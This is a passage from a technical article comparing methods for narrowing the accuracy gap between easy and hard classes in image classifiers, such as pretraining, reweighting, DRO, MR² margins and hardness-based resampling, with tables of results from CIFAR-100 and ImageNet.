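| From scratch, without the 300-epoch schedule | 92.2 | 79.6 | 59.6 | 77.1 |
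| From scratch, 300 epochs | 94.3 | 84.3 | 64.8 | 81.1 |
| Masked pretraining | 95.4 | 86.6 | 68.9 | 83.6 |
| Masked pretraining and GPaCo | 95.5 | 87.2 | 69.1 | 84.0 |

Compared with training from scratch for 300 epochs, pretraining raised accuracy by 4.1 points on the hard third of classes and 1.1 points on the easy third, shrinking the gap between them from 29.5 to 26.5 points. Regression to the mean does not favour either network, because the class ranking came from a different network, ResNet-50.

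The 300-epoch schedule helped even more, raising accuracy on the hard third of classes by 5.2 points without any pretraining, so an engineer should make sure the existing network is fully trained before trying anything else. Pretraining improved the network in general but gave hard classes no special help, since it removed 19% of the errors on easy classes and 12% of those on hard ones.

Contrastive pretraining teaches a network to give two altered copies of one picture similar features. With a ResNet-50, it raised accuracy on the hardest third of classes by only 0.2 points, while GPaCo raised it by 0.6. Masked pretraining appears to help far more, but it was tested on a different kind of network.

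On small datasets, pretraining on ImageNet can greatly improve worst-class accuracy, as the Flowers102 results showed earlier. On Food-101, pretraining seemed to hurt the worst class with a ResNet-50, but Cui and colleagues found that it raised worst-class accuracy from 48.8% to 57.2% with the smaller ResNet-18.

Pretraining takes a lot of compute, though developers can often download a pretrained network. Stronger data augmentation takes less and gave ViT-B a similar gain on the hardest third of classes. Developers can also weaken the augmentation for classes that the network wrongly predicts for images of other classes.

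### Giving hard classes more weight

Reweighting multiplies the loss on each picture by a weight ω that depends on its class:

$$L=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\omega_{y_i}\,\ell(x_i,y_i)$$

If cats have a weight of 2, a mistake on a cat changes the network as much as two equally bad mistakes on trucks. Reweighting does not make the classes easier to separate. In the earlier example of a narrow and a wide class with overlapping features, doubling the weight of the wide class moves the best border to −1/3, the position that equalised the errors but raised their average.

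Most reweighting methods come from research on long-tailed data and calculate the weights or margins from class sizes. When all classes are the same size, the weights are equal and logit adjustment reduces to the ordinary loss. LDAM adds a margin proportional to *P*(*y*)^(−1/4), where *P*(*y*) is the frequency of the correct class. With 100 equal classes, this factor is about 3.2 for every class, so the loss still contains a margin but favours no class. When Zhu and colleagues tried LDAM on balanced data, accuracy on the hard third changed by +0.3 points on CIFAR-100 and −0.3 on ImageNet.

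Class size can be a poor guide to raising worst-class accuracy, even on imbalanced data. *Deep Minimax Classifiers for Imbalanced Datasets* (2025) argues that most methods don't raise it effectively because their losses depend only on class size, not on the network's accuracy on each class.

Cui and colleagues adapted two long-tail methods to balanced data by replacing class frequency with what they call effective frequency, the average probability that a trained network gives to the correct class:

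$$\text{EF}_k=\frac{1}{|X_k|}\sum_{x\in X_k}p_k(x)$$

Here *X*ₖ is the set of validation pictures in class *k*. A class with an effective frequency of 0.5 counts as rarer than one with 0.9, so logit adjustment would require its score to beat the easier class's score by an extra ln(0.9/0.5) ≈ 0.59.

On ImageNet, this version of logit adjustment raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on the hard third from 59.4% to 61.4%, but lowered it on the medium third from 81.1% to 79.8% and on the easy third from 93.1% to 91.7%. The network therefore classified about 330 more pictures correctly in the hard third and about 450 fewer in the other two combined. The second method, which changes the class weights, gave almost the same result. On CIFAR-100, logit adjustment raised accuracy on the hard third by 0.3 points and lowered it on the easy third by 0.7.

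Regression to the mean may explain part of even the 2-point gain on ImageNet. The same ResNet-50 served as the baseline and ranked the classes, so this effect could raise accuracy on the hard third by up to 2.3 points and lower it on the easy third. In their contrastive learning experiments, Cui and colleagues also trained an ordinary ResNet-50 with a different recipe. It reached 62.0% on the hard third and 93.4% on the easy third, better than the reweighted networks on both.

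### Training for the worst group

Other methods set their weights during training. JTT ("just train twice") trains one network, then trains a second with more weight on the training pictures that the first misclassified. LfF ("learning from failure") trains two networks side by side and gives the second more weight on pictures that are hard for the first.

Both methods lowered accuracy on all three thirds of CIFAR-100's classes in Cui and colleagues' experiments. LfF reduced it by 2.4 points on the hard third and 1.8 points on the easy third. Zhu and colleagues also found losses on every third, on both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, though the two papers are not fully independent. These methods are designed for data in which a network learns a misleading shortcut, such as recognising water birds by the water behind them. In such data, the most useful pictures are those that contradict the shortcut.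 On CIFAR-100, many of the misclassified pictures are probably blurred, ambiguous or mislabelled, and the network learns little from extra weight on those.

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) adjusts the weights continuously. It looks for the network weights θ with the lowest loss under the worst choice of group weights *q*:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{q}\;\sum_k q_k\,L_k(\theta),\qquad q_k\ge 0,\quad \sum_k q_k=1$$

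Here *L*ₖ is the average loss on group *k*. In the usual version, the program multiplies each group's weight by *e* to the power η*L*ₖ after each step, then rescales the weights so they add up to 1. With two equally weighted groups, losses of 0.2 and 1.2, and η = 1, the weights become 27% and 73%.

Zhu and colleagues applied DRO with each class as a group. It raised overall accuracy by 0.7 points on both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but the accuracy gap between easy and hard classes barely changed on CIFAR-100 (27.8 to 27.9 points) and shrank only slightly on ImageNet (34.7 to 33.8). FairDRO, a later variant, raised overall accuracy by about 1 point, with gaps of 28.0 points on CIFAR-100 and 34.2 on ImageNet.

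One likely reason is that DRO measures the loss on training pictures. By the end of training, a large network fits nearly all of them, including those from hard classes. The loss on every class is then close to zero, so the class weights stop changing and have little effect.

### Retraining only the final layer

If a developer cannot afford to retrain the network, the final layer is the cheapest part to change. Du and Wu keep the features fixed and train a new final layer to maximise the geometric mean of the class recalls. Recall changes in jumps, so they replace it with *p̄*ₖ, the average probability of the correct class over the pictures of class *k* in a training step:

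$$L_{\text{GM}}=-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ln\bar p_k$$

The derivative of this loss with respect to *p̄*ₖ is −1/(*K p̄*ₖ), so its magnitude is twice as large for a class with an average probability of 0.4 as for one with 0.8. This difference remains when the classes are equally large, whereas weights based on class size would then all be the same.

However, the evidence comes from long-tailed data. On the thinned version of CIFAR-100, the new layer raised the lowest recall of an ordinarily trained network from 0% to 6% and its mean accuracy from 38.7% to 41.1%. With PaCo, a stronger method, the lowest recall rose from 5% to 9%, but mean accuracy fell from 51.2% to 50.5%. Strong classes lost recall, so Du and Wu averaged the probabilities from the old and new layers. This raised PaCo's lowest recall to 15% and lowered its mean accuracy to 49.8%.

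*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) studied groups within classes and found that retraining a network's final layer improved worst-group accuracy only when the retraining also balanced the classes. Without balancing, worst-group accuracy fell or stayed within one standard deviation of its earlier value. If most of the improvement comes from balancing, retraining should help little when the network has already learned from balanced data.

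### Bounding the worst-class error

Saito, Matsuo and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding the Worst-class Error*, work directly on the largest class error in the training data:

$$\hat U(h)=\max_k \hat R_k(h)$$

where *R̂*ₖ(*h*) is the share of class *k*'s training pictures that classifier *h* gets wrong. A deep network can drive this maximum to zero by memorising the pictures, and would then do badly on new ones. They therefore set a limit instead, and look for a classifier with

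$$\hat U(h)<1-\theta$$

With θ = 0.9, for instance, every class must have a training error below 10%, but nothing rewards the network for going further.

They count errors instead of using the cross-entropy loss because the class with the highest loss can differ from the class with the most errors. Suppose classes A and B have ten pictures each. In class A, the network gets one picture wrong with a loss of 5 and nine right with a loss of 0.1 each, for an average loss of 0.59. In class B, it gets four wrong with a loss of 0.9 each and six right with a loss of 0.1 each, for an average of 0.42. Class B has four times as many errors as class A despite its lower average loss.

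To reach the limit, Saito and colleagues use boosting, which trains a series of networks and combines their votes. Ordinary boosting gives more weight to individual pictures that earlier networks misclassified. Their version weights whole classes, and raises the weights of those that still exceed the limit. Under the paper's assumptions about each network in the series, the combined classifier satisfies the limit on the training data after enough rounds. A very strict limit may be impossible for any classifier to meet, so θ needs tuning.

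Their bound for new pictures depends on the number of training pictures in the smallest class or the class that is hardest to distinguish. For balanced data, this suggests collecting more pictures of the hardest class.

Saito and colleagues report lower worst-class error than competing methods on both balanced and imbalanced data. Their method requires training and running many networks instead of one. Combining networks usually improves accuracy anyway, so the right baseline is an ordinary ensemble with the same number of networks.

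### Larger margins for widely spread classes

The margin regularisation method MR², by Zhu and colleagues, changes the loss in two ways: it asks for a larger margin on classes whose features are more spread out, and it penalises the spread itself. For a picture of class *y*, the margin loss is

$$\ell_{\gamma}=\ln\left[1+\sum_{k\neq y}\exp\left(\frac{z_k-z_y}{\gamma_y}\right)\right]$$

where *z* stands for the class scores and γ for the class margins. With γ = 1, this is the ordinary cross-entropy loss. Take the earlier picture of a cat with scores of 2 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and −1 for "truck". Its loss is 0.35 when γ = 1 but 0.60 when γ = 2. To bring the loss back to 0.35, the network has to double the lead of "cat" over the other two classes.

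The margin of each class is

$$\gamma_y=\bar c\,K\,\frac{a_y^{1/3}}{\sum_k a_k^{1/3}},\qquad a_k=\|\boldsymbol{\mu}_k\|^2+s_k^2$$

where **μ**ₖ and *s*ₖ² are again the average and the spread of the class's features, and *c̄* is the average margin, which the developer sets. The program updates **μ**ₖ and *s*ₖ² during training with running averages. It cannot learn the margins as ordinary weights, because the network could then lower its loss simply by shrinking them.

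The representation term looks at pairs of pictures from the same class. The average squared distance between two such pictures is 2*s*ₖ². If *s̄* is the average of *s*ₖ² over all classes, the term for picture *x* is

$$\ell_{s}=\ln\left[1+\sum_{x^+}\exp\left(\|\phi(x)-\phi(x^+)\|^2-2\bar s\right)\right]$$

where *x*⁺ runs over the other pictures of the class. Pairs that are further apart than 2*s̄* add the most, so the penalty falls mainly on classes with more than average spread. The total loss is ℓ_γ + λℓ_s. The best settings on CIFAR-100 were about *c̄* = 2 and λ = 0.5, and accuracy changed little when λ was somewhat higher or lower.

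#### What the error bound explains

The cube root comes from a bound on the average error on new pictures. In words, this error is at most a multiple of the training loss, plus a complexity term, plus a small remainder. The complexity term shrinks with more training pictures and grows with the sum of *a*ₖ/γₖ² over the classes. Larger margins therefore reduce it, but they also make the training loss harder to minimise. For a fixed average margin, the sum is smallest when

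$$-\frac{2a_k}{\gamma_k^3}+v=0$$

for every class, with the same constant *v*. Each margin is then proportional to the cube root of *a*ₖ.

These margins make the bounds for individual classes more even but not equal. If one class has twice the *a* of another, its complexity term is about 41% larger with equal margins and about 12% larger with the cube-root rule.

The bound motivates the formula but is too loose to predict or guarantee a real network's accuracy. For ImageNet, the complexity term would be about 158 even if the highest possible score were no larger than the margin, and an error rate cannot exceed 1.

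The formula also makes margins differ less between classes than its description suggests. On ImageNet, the mean spread was about a third of the length of the class average. If two classes have averages of equal length and spreads of 0.25 and 0.45 times that length, their margins differ by only 4%.

#### Results on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

Zhu and colleagues tested each part separately with a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-100. The gap in the last column is the easy-minus-hard gap.

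| Training loss | Easy (%) | Medium (%) | Hard (%) | All (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 84.5 | 71.0 | 56.7 | 70.9 | 27.8 |
| Same margin for every class | 84.6 | 70.8 | 56.5 | 70.6 | 28.1 |
| Class-specific margins | 85.1 | 72.9 | 60.4 | 72.8 | 24.7 |
| Representation term with *s̄* = 0 | 85.0 | 72.2 | 57.6 | 71.6 | 27.4 |
| Representation term | 85.4 | 73.1 | 58.8 | 72.3 | 26.6 |
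| Margins and representation term (MR²) | 85.9 | 73.8 | 61.9 | 73.9 | 24.0 |

A uniform margin did not help, but class-specific margins raised accuracy on the hard third of classes by 3.7 points, and the representation term added another 1.5. The 3.7-point gain is large if the margins differ by only a few per cent, so an independent replication would be valuable.

When CLIP's image network was fine-tuned on ImageNet, MR² raised accuracy on the hard third of classes from 56.4% to 59.6% and on the easy third from 91.1% to 91.5%. The gap fell from 34.7 to 31.9 points, so more than nine-tenths of it remained. MR² still narrowed the gap more than any of the 13 rival methods in the same comparison, whose gaps ranged from 33.8 to 35.4 points on ImageNet and from 27.4 to 29.9 on CIFAR-100.

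The explanation for the ImageNet gain is less certain. CLIP scales every feature vector to length 1, so *a*ₖ equals 1 for every class and the formula gives them all the same margin. Zhu and colleagues instead measure length with the 3-norm, the cube root of the sum of the cubed absolute values. This is larger when a few features dominate, which is not the same as a wide spread. They also tried the 1-norm, the sum of the absolute values, which tends to be small when the 3-norm is large. The two norms should therefore give the largest margins to different classes, yet both raised accuracy on the hard third, by 2.8 points with the 3-norm and 1.8 with the 1-norm. With CLIP, much of the gain may come from the representation term, which accounted for 1.0 of the 1.7 points of overall improvement in the main comparison.

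MR² also helped other networks. The table shows accuracy before and after.

| Dataset and network | Easy (%) | Hard (%) | All (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-22-10 | 89.6 → 90.7 | 65.4 → 70.2 | 78.4 → 81.2 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 from scratch | 88.5 → 89.9 | 52.6 → 55.9 | 71.7 → 74.2 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B with masked pretraining | 94.5 → 94.8 | 62.7 → 66.1 | 80.4 → 82.0 |
| ImageNet, contrastive ResNet-50 with fixed features | 89.0 → 89.6 | 50.7 → 52.7 | 71.1 → 72.4 |

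In the last row, only the final layer was trained, using the class-specific margins. The hard third gained 2 points even though the features stayed the same, so poor features cannot explain the whole gap in that network.

Some of these baselines are weak. The ordinary ResNet-50 that Cui and colleagues trained for the same 300 epochs reached 77.8% overall, compared with 74.2% with MR² here. A better training recipe may help more than the new loss, but the two seem to work together. With AutoAug, MR² still raised CLIP's accuracy on the hard third of classes from 57.5% to 61.1%.

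The method is simple to add to an existing training program. But if the program compares only pictures in the same training step, a step with 512 pictures from 1,000 classes contains, on average, about half as many other pictures of a given picture's class as the one needed for a comparison, so the representation term often has nothing to compare. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that MR² does not deal with label errors or with classes that appear in the same picture. For ambiguous classes, relabelling should come before MR².

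### Training on more pictures of hard classes

Pukowski and Osmani change the data instead of the loss. Their procedure, hardness-based resampling, has four steps:

1. Train ten networks and average their hardness estimates for each training picture.
2. Average the estimates within each class *k* to get its hardness *H*ₖ, and set its new size in proportion.
3. Remove the easiest pictures from classes that are now too large.
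4. Add pictures to classes that are now too small.

If every class starts with *n* pictures, the target size of class *k* is

$$b_k=\left\lfloor\frac{H_k}{\sum_j H_j}\,K n\right\rfloor,\qquad b'_k=n+\left\lfloor\alpha\,(b_k-n)\right\rfloor$$

The brackets mean rounding down, and α controls how much the class sizes change. Suppose three classes have 500 pictures each and hardness values of 4, 5 and 6. With α = 1, their new sizes are 400, 500 and 600, and with α = 2 they are 300, 500 and 700.

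The rule gives a class that is twice as hard twice as many pictures, but the hardness estimate has no natural zero. Pukowski and Osmani shift and invert its scale before using it, and a different shift would change all the ratios. In practice, α has to be tuned. They used values up to 5 on CIFAR-10 and up to 2 on CIFAR-100, where a value of 3 clearly lowered overall accuracy.

#### Copies, blends and new pictures

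Copying pictures of a hard class amounts to giving them more weight. This helps on long-tailed data, because the rare classes otherwise have little influence on the network. On balanced data, every class already has the same number of pictures, and the network fits almost all of them by the end of training. More copies add no information about pictures outside the training set. Blends made with SMOTE have much the same limitation.

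Pukowski and Osmani describe the effect of copies and blends as negligible, which was true on CIFAR-10. But in their significance tests on reduced versions of CIFAR-100, copying narrowed the gap between easy and hard classes by 8 to 21 times its standard error. The effect was about half as large as with new pictures. Part of it may come from removing pictures of the easy classes, which makes the network worse at them.

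To test the value of new pictures, they first held a random 33% to 75% of each class in reserve. Adding reserved pictures to the hard classes narrowed the gap by about 1 point on CIFAR-10 and 4 points on CIFAR-100, compared with networks trained on the equally reduced but balanced data.

Developers who have already used all their real images can add synthetic ones. Pukowski and Osmani took theirs from a public collection of a million images made with a diffusion model. Choosing among the hardest images, those on which trained networks had the least confidence in the correct class, reduced the gap nearly twice as much as choosing at random. The hardest images narrowed the gap on CIFAR-100 from 16.5 to 13.8 points, as mentioned earlier. Elsewhere they report a reduction of only about 1 point, possibly for a lower value of α.

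The precision gap widened as the recall gap narrowed, because the networks predicted hard classes more often. Recall on easy classes fell. Average recall and precision stayed about the same or rose slightly, so the method mostly redistributed errors across classes.

### Other methods from 2025 and 2026

Much of the recent work on class gaps concerns networks trained to resist attacks. Shah and colleagues list several such methods, including CFA, which adapts the attack strength to each class, and the 2025 method CODA, which adjusts the class distribution during adversarial training. These methods do not necessarily help ordinary networks. In 2025, Jin and colleagues proposed a confusion-matrix penalty for adversarial training, which Zhu and colleagues then applied to training without attacks. On CIFAR-100, it raised accuracy by 0.4 points on the hard third of classes and by 0.6 points on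 the easy third. On ImageNet, it raised accuracy on the hard third by 0.2 points and lowered overall accuracy by 0.1 points.

They also tested CMIC-DL, a 2025 method that encourages compact, well-separated classes. It raised the hard third by only 0.1 points on each dataset.

### Comparing the remedies

The next table lists the main results, with changes in percentage points and the easy-minus-hard gap in the last column. The results come from different networks, baselines and class rankings, so they do not show which remedy would work best on the same network.

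| Remedy | Dataset and network | Easy | Hard | All | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked pretraining | ImageNet, ViT-B | +1.1 | +4.1 | +2.5 | 29.5 → 26.5 |
| Reweighting (logit adjustment) | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | −1.4 | +2.0 | −0.2 | 33.7 → 30.3 |
| Reweighting (logit adjustment) | CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34-10 | −0.7 | +0.3 | −0.1 | 22.1 → 21.1 |
| JTT | CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34-10 | −0.9 | −0.5 | −0.7 | 22.1 → 21.7 |
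| FairDRO | ImageNet, CLIP ResNet-50 | +0.4 | +0.9 | +0.9 | 34.7 → 34.2 |
| MR² | CIFAR-100, ResNet-32 | +1.4 | +5.2 | +3.0 | 27.8 → 24.0 |
| MR² | ImageNet, CLIP ResNet-50 | +0.4 | +3.2 | +1.7 | 34.7 → 31.9 |
| Resampling with hard synthetic pictures | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | lower | higher | about the same | 16.5 → 13.8 |

For resampling, the "easy" classes are those that lose pictures and the "hard" classes are those that gain them, rather than thirds of the classes. The smaller starting gap for resampling therefore does not mean that its baseline was more equal.

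An engineer could reasonably start with a fully trained or pretrained network and a good augmentation recipe, then try MR². Real pictures of the hard classes are also worth collecting if affordable. Reweighting makes sense when errors on one class are more serious than errors on others, since the developer then has a reason to accept lower accuracy on the other classes.

### Is the reduction real?

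JTT narrowed the gap on CIFAR-100 by 0.4 points while lowering accuracy on all three thirds. The reduction in the gap equals the gain on hard classes plus the loss on easy ones, so an auditor can calculate how much of it comes from the loss. Reweighting narrowed the gap on ImageNet by 3.4 points, and 1.4 of those points (41%) came from lower accuracy on the easy third. On CIFAR-100, the share was 70%.

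Precision shows whether a network has become better at recognising a hard class. Suppose a class has 100 test pictures, and the old network gives that class's label to 90 pictures, 60 of them correctly. Two new networks both get 70 right. One gives the label 95 times, so precision rises from 67% to 74%. The other gives it 130 times, so precision falls to 54%. The second network gets more of the class right mainly because it uses the label more often.

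A developer can get that second result without any training, by adding a constant to the scores of the hard classes. As a control, the developer can tune these constants on held-out images until overall accuracy matches that of the new method, then compare worst-class accuracy. If the new method's worst-class accuracy is no higher, it has only moved the boundaries between classes.

A method can shrink the gap without giving hard classes extra help, because removing the same share of errors from every class shrinks the gap by that share. Masked pretraining removed 13% of all errors but shrank the gap by only 10%. MR² removed 10% of all errors on CIFAR-100 and shrank the gap by 14%, while on ImageNet it removed 7% and shrank the gap by 8%. The CIFAR-100 gap fell by 3.8 points from 27.8, but removing 10% of errors from every class would have lowered it to 24.9, so only about 0.9 points of the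 drop reflects extra help for hard classes.
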